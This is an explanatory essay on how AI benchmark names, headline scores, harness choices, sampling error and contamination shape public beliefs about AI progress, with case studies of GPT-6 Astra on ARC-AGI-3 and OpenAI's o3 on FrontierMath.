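# How benchmark names and headline scores shape beliefs about AI progress

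## What a benchmark is and how its score reaches the public

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission, reports that companies advertise new models with benchmark scores. It also notes that the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks among the means of deciding which models carry systemic risk. Newspaper readers usually see only the benchmark's name and a percentage, called the headline score, and rarely see the test questions.

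### From 200 answers to one percentage

An invented benchmark, the General Science Reasoning Test, has 200 multiple-choice questions. Each question and its correct answer make up an item. The scoring rule gives one point if the model picks the right letter and zero otherwise. A program gives the model all 200 questions, marks its answers and averages the points. If the model gets 150 right, the average is 150/200, and its developer reports 75%.

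The average hides which questions the model failed, so two models can both score 75% with hardly a wrong answer in common. Calculating an average also doesn't show that the questions test reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and described each by the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task, the metric and the claim its makers draw from the results. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The makers have to argue that success on the word problems is evidence of such reasoning. Using a name such as "General Science Reasoning Test" assumes that kind of connection without arguing for it, which is why the computer scientist Drew McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics.

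The 200 questions are also only a sample. The makers could have written 200 others of the same kind, and the model might then have got 144 right, or 157. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark in this way, as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions, and gives the standard error of the score, a measure of how far it would typically wander from one draw to another. For right-or-wrong items, with a share *p* correct out of *n* questions, it is

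√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.75 × 0.25/200) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so here it runs from about 69% to 81%.

Suppose a rival model now scores 77%. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 4.3 points, and the 95% interval for the rival's lead runs from roughly −6 to +10, so the rival may well be the worse model. When both models answered the same questions, Miller recommends taking the difference on each question, which is more precise because models tend to get the same questions wrong. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the lead drops to 3 points, and the interval still includes zero. For a 2-point lead just to clear the 95% threshold, the test would need about 3,500 questions with the first method and about half as many with the second.

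Real benchmarks are often no larger than the invented one. GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of hard science problems, has 198 questions. When the research group Epoch AI tested one model on it with several prompts and sampling settings, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model, listed GPQA Diamond scores of 96.0% for Astra, 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 94.6% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Each question is worth about half a point, so Astra's lead over Sol is fewer than three questions.

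Readers seldom get the information they need to judge such gaps. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The simple formula can also understate the standard error when a test's questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that adjusting for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. According to *evalci* (2026), a software package for this kind of analysis, a 2-point gap is often within the noise even on a few thousand items.

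### What the standard error leaves out

The standard error of a benchmark score reflects chance variation in the choice of questions and in the model's answers, but not whether the benchmark tests the right thing. Adding questions to a benchmark that tests the wrong thing makes its score more precise without making it relevant.

The ability that test makers want to measure is the *construct*. In the invented test it is scientific reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that ability. Bean, Hafner and colleagues give an example of poor validity in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*. LinkedIn tells fast players of its puzzle games that they are smarter than 95% of CEOs, but speed at sudoku is an unreliable measure of intelligence. Just over half of the articles in their larger review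 offered any evidence about construct validity.

A *human baseline* is the score of a stated group of people on the same test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of small puzzle games without instructions. Its makers tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

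The *harness* is the software around a model during a test, which sets its tools, its memory and how it receives instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI's own harness let it retain its earlier reasoning. Harnesses matter most in tests where the model has to act over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness shifted one model's result by up to 15%.

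*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. OpenAI worried about contamination on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months. The drop is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit.

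*AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. What counts as evidence of AGI depends on the exact definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) quotes this phrase alongside the company's claim to have reached that era. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. A machine that outperformed humans at most paid work, but needed far more practice than they do, would meet OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's.

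A *timeline forecast* is a probability distribution over the date of a named AI milestone. For example, in July 2026 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the first general AI system at November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

### The route of one result

Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is easy to trace from the test's makers to the public because the people who handled it left a written record.

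*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test in which a player must explore an unfamiliar game, infer its goal and plan how to reach it, without language or outside knowledge. People can solve every game. When Astra appeared in September, ARC Prize published twelve scores for it, covering six levels of reasoning effort under each of two harnesses. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% under the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored between 96.7% and 99.9% under the other harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compress long sessions. ARC Prize also gave the cost of every run, pointed out that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, and wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The table of scores still leaves out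 most of what happened in play, including which games a run failed and how.

OpenAI's announcement left out most of the conditions. It gave the 99.9% score in its opening paragraph but mentioned the harness only in a footnote, where OpenAI said that the changed settings better match real use and do not specifically target this test. The results table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a note under the tables, scores are "the maximum at any effort", and the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate what a typical run would give. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the draft sent to journalists before the launch gave the score as 98.6%. ARC Prize's table lists both scores, with 98.6% at the highest effort setting and 99.9% at a lower one. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a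 few percentage points", which would have been useful to state beside the scores.

News coverage used the test's name to convey what the result meant. Franzen's headline was "Welcome to the AGI era", a remark by OpenAI's president, and the article explained the harness only much further down. Writing in Chinese, 李 (2026) reported in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* that the model had got nearly full marks on "the AGI test". The Next Web (2026) compared Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor's 7.8% without mentioning that the two scores came from different harnesses. The outlet later criticized its own coverage in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison and calls even that an enormous jump. The article also acknowledges that any developer can use the features in OpenAI's harness, so 99.9% is a genuine result for the model and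 that software together.

Headlines can include the condition under which a score was achieved. On launch day, Buntz (2026) reported both results in the headline of *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. The second half of the headline gives the nearly perfect score and links it to a special adapter. A handful of articles cannot show whether headlines more often include or omit the condition.

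Forecasters need a number they can plot against time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built its original forecasting model on the time horizon measured by METR, an evaluation organisation. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes at a given success rate. The group used this measure to estimate when companies would have an "Automated Coder", an AI that the leading developer would rather keep than its human programmers. A trend line of scores doesn't show what the tasks involved. It also leaves out the caveats in the footnotes, unless the modeller accounts for them by widening the uncertainty. The modeller must also assume how high the line has to go before the milestone arrives, because no benchmark contains that information.

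### From a high score to a nearer AGI

Someone who reads "99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" and concludes that AGI is close has usually taken these steps without separating them:

1. The score is high.
2. So the system has the ability in the test's name.
3. So AI as a whole has advanced.
4. So AGI is nearer.

Each inference can fail while the others hold. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the stronger the evidence for it must be. Its example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Expecting the system to manage textbook linear algebra is a modest step, but crediting it with human-expert reasoning is a far larger one, because such reasoning also requires common sense and adaptability, which Olympiad problems hardly test. The paper also warns against discarding a score because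 it cannot support the larger claim, since it may still be good evidence for the modest one.

Inferring ability from a score is a mistake if something other than that ability produced the right answers. On the invented science test, a model that had memorised 100 of the answers and got half of the rest right would also score 75%.

A real ability may still be limited to one system or one kind of task, in which case it is weak evidence about AI as a whole. Astra's gains over Sol, for example, varied widely between tests. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, OpenAI listed Astra at 61.2 and Sol at 60.9, both behind a model from its competitor Anthropic at 65.7. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work on a computer, Astra scored 64.6%, nearly triple Sol's 22.4%. A reader who saw only the first result would have formed a very different idea of Astra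 from one who saw only the second.

General progress also does not always bring the expected date of AGI forward, because forecasters have usually allowed for some progress already. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares predictions with results. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, the best score rose from 0.60 to 1.13 after the forecasts were made, close to the median forecast of 1.1. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 55.0% to 80.9%, below the median forecast of 88%. These were large advances, but they gave the median forecaster little reason to expect AGI sooner.

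When an inference from a score fails, the score no longer supports the conclusion, though other evidence may still establish it. Low scores can also mislead. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but it scored so poorly on ARC-AGI-3 that OpenAI investigated. Changing two settings in the harness tripled its score.

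## What a benchmark's name claims and what the test measures

AI researchers in the 1970s often named parts of their programs after mental abilities. A programmer might call a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, or a data structure GOAL. Drew McDermott objected in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) that programmers who used such names were assuming what they still had to show. The name UNDERSTAND reminds the programmer what the loop is for, but the loop may not achieve that purpose. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. According to Ireson-Paine's summary of the essay, McDermott admitted he had made the same mistake.

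One of the essay's examples is the General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program from the 1950s. By 1976 most people used only the initials. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* page quotes McDermott's remark that "GPS" had become "a colorless term denoting a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles", while the full name had caused "needless excitement and distraction". In McDermott's view, researchers who choose an ambitious name are begging the question "until proven innocent", so later evidence can justify the name.

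Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applied the criticism to tests in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She lists three language benchmarks: SQuAD, a question-answering test from Stanford; RACE, named as a test of reading comprehension; and GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation. The best programs had scored above the human baseline on all three, and news outlets ran headlines such as "Computers are getting better than humans at reading".

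Mitchell had two objections. The tests covered very limited versions of the abilities in their names, so even a genuine success showed less than the headline implied. Many also let programs take shortcuts, using statistical patterns in the questions to get right answers without the skill. A program that relies on shortcuts may fail on new passages of the same kind, so its score is weak evidence of even the limited ability.

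### What different names imply

Names like "reading comprehension" refer to one ability, while the "General" in GLUE adds a claim about breadth. GLUE's items are English sentences and sentence pairs that the model has to classify, for example by deciding whether one sentence follows from another. According to Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, GLUE's makers collected 30 task proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then discarded many for practical reasons such as licensing, awkward formats and too little room for improvement. The remaining tasks were a reasonable set of problems that language researchers found interesting in 2018, but they covered little on negation and nothing on pragmatics, the study of how meaning depends on the situation.

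Other names include a level of difficulty. GPQA is short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", and journalists and companies often describe such questions as "PhD-level". The phrase describes how hard the questions are for people, but readers can easily assume that a model that answers them can do what a person with a doctorate does. This inference is unsafe because the tasks that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for machines. Mitchell cites a long line of evidence for this difference, including the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that it is easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old.

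The newest systems still show this mismatch. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got between 96% and 98% right on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of each prompt. These models also perform at what Kelly and colleagues call breakthrough level in mathematics, programming and science. Their lapses don't invalidate those results, but they show that a model can pass a graduate-level test without being reliable at every easier task.

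OpenAI's GDPval is named after gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval and another test, Agent's Last Exam, for choosing their fields by share of GDP or from O*NET, a US classification of occupations. They argue that AI's effects fall very unevenly across the economy, so a test of the most advanced models should concentrate on fields where those models are worth their price. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

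Kan and colleagues are promoting a rival product, but the disagreement is real, and it means that two benchmarks with GDP in their names choose their tasks by opposite rules. Neither score converts into a share of GDP. A model that succeeds on half the sampled tasks has not shown that it could produce half of an economy's output, because jobs include much work that no one has turned into a test item.

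The most ambitious names, such as ARC-AGI and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, refer to intelligence as a whole. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes its index more modestly, as a composite of tasks that reflect how people use AI today. Since October 2026, the index has given equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a category called "general". The October revision added two benchmarks, upgraded three and removed three. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had listed at 61.2 on the index in September, scored 57 on the new version. The index kept its name, so someone who didn't know the tasks had changed might think the model had become worse.

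### An exam with two titles

The name *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) suggests finality. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, released the test in January 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, on systems-analysis.ru, reports that the idea came from a conversation between Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, and Elon Musk, who thought existing tests were too easy and wanted problems that "a world-class expert could do". *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that the makers first planned to call the test "Humanity's Last Stand".

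*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) defines "last" more narrowly than its title suggests. It presents the test as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", meaning the last one needed whose questions each have a single answer that a marker can check. Many tests of other types might still be needed. The paper also says that a high score would not by itself suggest AGI or the ability to do research independently.

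HLE consists of 2,500 very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Mathematics accounts for 41% of them, and the humanities and social sciences together for 9%. Examples in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* include translating ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and stating how many paired tendons a particular bone supports in a hummingbird.

When the test came out, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its o1 model 8%, according to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*. The scores were low partly because the organisers chose questions that the best models of the day got wrong. Selecting questions this way gives those models low scores at first, however much they know in general. By early 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached roughly 50%.

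In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the full exam in the index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. The company's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the original among its legacy evaluations.

A perfect score on the original HLE might have required some wrong answers. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions and reported that about 29% had official answers that conflicted with evidence in peer-reviewed papers. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18% of the exam. If the same error rate held across all of those questions, about 5% of the exam would be affected, and a model with better information than the question-writer would lose marks. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the mentions of HLE in developers' 2025 announcements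 came after FutureHouse published its review.

*Nature* later published a version of the paper under a new title, "A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities", as Economist Writing Every Day's *Humanity's Last Exam in Nature* points out. The new title is close to what McDermott recommended, because it describes the questions and leaves readers to decide what a score implies. The old name is still widely used, and a Texas A&M article, *Don't Panic* (2026), reassures readers that despite its "apocalyptic name" the exam isn't meant to suggest the end of human relevance.

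### Whether any dataset can stand for general ability

If a test is narrower than its name, the obvious remedy is to add more subjects and more questions. Raji and colleagues argue that this cannot work for names that refer to a general ability. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every dataset is finite and has particular contents, which particular people chose from the material available to them.
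2. To represent a wider domain, test makers need an account of what the domain contains, so that they can choose items from it systematically. Nobody has an agreed account of this kind for general vision or general language understanding.
3. Therefore no dataset can stand for such an ability, whatever its size.

The paper takes its title from a *Sesame Street* picture book in which Grover, a puppet monster, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall, and a last door, marked "Everything Else", that leads outside. Adding another room would not make the museum complete, because there would still be a world outside.

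Raji and colleagues support the first premise with details of real datasets. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, helped start the current era of AI, and one of its creators described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Its makers took their categories from WordNet, an English dictionary database that linguists had built for another purpose. The labels range from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". In the 2011 version, 45% of the images whose country researchers could identify came from the United States and only about 1% from China. A collection built from Hindi search terms would contain very different pictures, even for an ordinary word such as "spice".

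Raji and colleagues limit their conclusion to claims of generality about a single skill, such as vision or language, and set AGI aside. They accept that benchmarks are useful, and they approve of older tests of speech recognition and machine translation because people can compare those tests with a practical job that someone wants a computer to do. For broader questions, they recommend other methods, such as studying a system's errors or removing one of its components to see what changes.

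The name GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) may have been meant as an aim. The benchmark's makers said they wanted to "spur development" of systems that could handle many language tasks. Researchers who know the test items are unlikely to mistake that aim for a result, but other people may not know the items. When Microsoft's DeBERTa model passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, the company presented the score as evidence of the field's progress, calling it "an important milestone toward general AI".

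A better reply is that the items are narrow, but that this matters less than Raji and colleagues think. A test could track a general ability if systems with more of that ability reliably score higher, just as the height of mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature without being a sample of the weather.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out how researchers can check this. Several tests of mathematical reasoning should rank models in similar ways, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should also agree with each other more closely than with tests of something else, which is discriminant validity. The simplest mathematical version is the latent factor model. It treats a model's score on a test, measured relative to the average model, as

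score = *λ* × *θ* + *e*,

where *θ* is the hidden ability, *λ* is how strongly the test responds to it, and *e* is everything peculiar to that test, including luck. Suppose that scores and ability are on a standard scale, and that the peculiarities of different tests are unrelated. The expected correlation between two tests is then the product of their *λ* values. Tests with values of 0.9 and 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.72. Researchers can observe the correlations and work backwards to estimate how much the tests share.

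This approach does not require a complete list of what mathematical reasoning contains, so it avoids the second premise. The calculation shows that the tests have something in common, but researchers still have to work out what it is. Models with more training may do better on every test, and so may models whose developers trained them on similar questions. The correlation also describes only the models used to calculate it. If a developer trains a new model specifically for one test, its score on that test can rise through *e* while *θ* stays the same.

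Some historical evidence suggests that narrow tests picked up broad progress. Raji and colleagues note that the deep learning movement depended on ImageNet and that GLUE gave the first effective demonstration of BERT, a breakthrough in language modelling. The methods that did well on these tests proved useful far beyond them. People who dismissed the scores because the test items were narrow would have missed this progress. But machines in 2021 still did not understand language in general, so it would have been wrong to read that year's GLUE scores as a sign that they did.

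Raji and colleagues' argument therefore holds against treating a score as a fair sample of general ability. The score could still be an indicator of general ability, but evidence for that has to come from outside the test, such as correlations with other tests or with performance at real work.

### How often test makers justify the link

Bean and colleagues checked how often researchers make that case. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, most of them from 2018 to 2024. A search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. A language model then screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each one, a reviewer answered a set of 21 questions.

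Of the papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon being measured. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", meaning that experts use the same word for different things or have no clear definition. In 61.2% of cases the phenomenon was a composite of several abilities, so a gain in any one of them could raise the score.

Benchmark makers often chose items for convenience. In 12.3% of the papers, they took all their items from easily obtained datasets, and 38.2% reused material from human exams or earlier benchmarks. Reuse can bring in unintended features. The AIME, an American mathematics competition that developers often use as a benchmark, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score on it wouldn't predict how well a language model handles large numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

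Only 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, although the indicator argument depends on this comparison. The other papers may describe good tests, but their readers have less reason to believe that a test called "reasoning" would give similar results to another test of the same name.

Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, is a generally valid test of solving such problems, but they ask for a clearer argument when anyone uses it as evidence of logical reasoning. GSM8K's creators said that the difficulty comes from a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and the problems also require arithmetic. Bean and colleagues add that models did markedly worse on a new set of similar questions, which suggests that contamination had raised the scores.

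The review's percentages are approximate, and some of its questions, such as whether a definition is "contested", leave room for judgement. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged a moderate 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference, and some of those appear prominently in announcements of new models.

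### What developers say the tests measure

Baack and colleagues collected the press releases and blog posts for 139 models released in 2025 by eleven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They recorded all 231 benchmarks mentioned in them and compared the developers' descriptions with what each benchmark's makers said it measured.

Few benchmarks were used across the whole industry. Of all the benchmarks, 63.2% were mentioned by only one developer each, and 38.5% appeared in only one model's announcement. The most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the fifteenth most popular in 16.0%. Some of this variety is to be expected, because the dataset covers models that produce images, sound and video as well as text, but it still makes it hard for readers to tell which of two models is better.

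Developers also described the same test in different ways. The makers of LiveCodeBench say it evaluates "code capabilities", but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under "reasoning". xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence", and Alibaba listed it at various times under instructions, "post-training" and "text".

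Writing code takes reasoning, so some of these labels are defensible. But one model's high "reasoning" score and another's high "coding" score could come from the same questions. McDermott worried about the names researchers give their own programs, whereas here a developer can give someone else's test a new name each time it releases a model.

Developers increasingly write the tests used on their own models. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used this way. More than half of those benchmarks dated from 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. In these cases the company chooses the test items and the benchmark's name and then announces the score, though it may well know best which abilities its customers need.

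Baack and colleagues looked most closely at five popular tests in a category they call "general knowledge application". At least one of the five appeared in 74.5% of the announcements they studied. The table compares the aims they found in the test makers' papers with the share of questions on science, mathematics, computing and engineering, which is a total calculated from their figures.

| Benchmark | Makers' aim | Share of questions in these subjects |
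|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Help people learn to supervise AI when its answers are hard to check | 100% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Test closed-ended questions at the edge of academic knowledge | 82%, including medicine |
| MMMU | Test college-level problems that combine text and images | 49%, plus 17% medicine |
| MMLU-Pro | Add harder, more reasoning-based questions to MMLU | 48%, plus 7% health |
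| MMLU | Measure knowledge across many subjects | 33% |

Baack and colleagues say that the five tests evaluate general abilities mostly through science, technology, engineering and mathematics. That is clearly true of GPQA Diamond and HLE, but not of MMLU. By their own count, 30.4% of all the questions in the five tests are about science, which includes mathematics, and 11.6% are about technology and engineering. The total is 42%, or a little over half if medicine is included. Every question counts equally in this total, so the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond hardly affect it. Newer and harder tests lean more heavily towards science, so "general knowledge" describes them least accurately.

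According to Baack and colleagues, the makers of all five tests also distinguish knowledge from reasoning, but none defines the distinction. The makers of GPQA and HLE required questions whose answers people cannot easily find online, and HLE's makers hoped that this would stop models from relying on memory. But a fact can be hard to find only because few people have written about it. The hummingbird question may call for a long chain of inference or for one obscure piece of anatomy, and a correct answer doesn't show which the model used.

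Baack and colleagues also argue that the makers neglected construct validity partly because they wanted to measure progress towards AGI. The evidence for this is stronger for some tests than for others. The makers of MMMU and MMLU-Pro explicitly refer to "Expert AGI", a level in a framework by Morris and colleagues. To reach it, a system must match the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The framework does not specify which tasks those are or how to identify the skilled adults, so the two benchmarks have an undefined target.

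More debatably, the researchers infer a story about AGI from phrases such as "frontier of human knowledge" for GPQA and HLE. HLE's makers said outright that a high score would not establish AGI, and GPQA's makers built their test for research on supervising AI. A developer who uses either score to suggest that AGI is near goes beyond what the makers wrote.

Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks in announcements work less as standard measurements than as flexible material for a story of progress. The inconsistent labels and scattered choice of tests in their data fit that reading, but cannot show what the announcements' writers intended. The study covers a single year, and one researcher categorized the benchmarks before the others reviewed the results.

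### Scoring a model as a percentage of AGI

Most benchmark makers leave the relation between their test and general intelligence vague. In October 2025 Hendrycks, who had also led the creation of MMLU, and many co-authors tried to make it explicit in *A Definition of AGI*. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten areas, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each weighted 10%. The areas are based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from the correlations between people's test scores. On this scale GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, a little under 60%.

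This is the most direct answer so far to the second premise of Raji and colleagues. The list of contents comes from a theory that existed before the models did, and a critic can dispute any item on it. But the theory describes people. Human abilities tend to occur together in certain patterns, so a test of one can stand in for others that nobody measured. A language model's abilities may follow a different pattern, and it could do very well on the items for an area while lacking abilities that would almost always accompany that performance in a person.

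A single percentage can also hide a missing ability. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A system with the same zero and full marks in the other nine areas would score 90%, though it couldn't retain anything it learned on a job from one week to the next. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give that system 0%. The theory gives no basis for choosing between the two calculations. The right choice depends on whether strength in one area can make up for the absence of another. For most kinds of work it can't, so the ten separate scores are more informative than the total. The total is also a poor measure of how long the remaining progress will take, because the last missing ability could take a month to build or many years.

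## What a headline score leaves out

Anyone who tests a model has to decide which version to use, how many attempts and how much compute to allow, which harness to run and which items to include. Other reasonable choices would change the score. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has accurate scores of both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The headline score is the one result that an announcement or news report features.

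### The choices behind one number

Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks itself, has described where results vary. On simple tests, the details of how the test is run hardly matter. For example, four common programs for running GPQA Diamond word the instructions differently, yet developers' scores match those from independent runs.

Changing the harness makes a larger difference, especially for weaker models. On SWE-bench Verified, it shifted the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15% and GPT-5's score by up to 11%. Testers can give every model the same standard harness, which makes the models easier to compare, or use each developer's own product, which comes closer to showing the best each model can do. Even the interface used to connect to a model can matter. The developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points on one test between its own interface and the standard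 one.

Some scores also cover only part of a test. OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical issues. If a model solved 334 of those 477, its developer could report 70%. The model's score on the full test could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 problems it solved.

Testers must also decide what to do when a model gives no answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes such a case on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Requests to Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept failing on 10 of the 290 problems, and Epoch marked these wrong after at least ten retries each. The model scored 38%, but would have scored about 41% if it had solved all ten. In November 2025 Epoch also let models use ten times as much text on each problem, because they were increasingly reaching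 the limit.

Allowing more attempts can raise a score a lot. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent try has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five tries. A five-try score is useful if somebody can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, but it overstates how often a user who asks once will get a right answer.

Benchmarks can also use the same name for a measure but mark answers by different rules. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks, three of which report a "safety score". One measures whether a model withholds forbidden information, another how safe it is for particular users, and the third how safe it is in medicine.

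Models with the same headline score can differ in cost. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol at 61 on its Intelligence Index, as OpenAI had. It also reported that Astra's price per token, the unit of text that developers charge for, was 2.5 times Sol's. Astra used fewer tokens but still cost more overall.

### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, a model it had not yet released, had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath. *'Manipulative and disgraceful'* (Meyer, 2025) reported that earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored below 2%. Epoch AI had built the test from unpublished problems that typically take a specialist several hours. In April 2025 Epoch tested the publicly released version of o3, which scored about 10%.

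Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between the two scores. OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch used 290, so the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, roughly a quarter of the gap.

*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) notes that the December score came from a prerelease version of the model. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had since made the model cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology. OpenAI had also used a lot of computing power for the December result. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said at the time that o3 got over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's 10% (Gülen, 2025), but that figure did not become the headline.

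Epoch adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, and that the different set of problems may have affected the score. The difference in problems alone probably can't explain the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If all 180 stayed in the test and o3 solved none of the problems added later, it would still have scored 15% on the full 300. Epoch took no part in OpenAI's runs, so it could not work out how much each difference contributed.

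By then the test was already controversial because OpenAI had paid for it. In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was still finalising as a holdout set for independent tests. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

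Epoch apologised and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, told *Fortune* that the presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful". Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout set, according to The Decoder.

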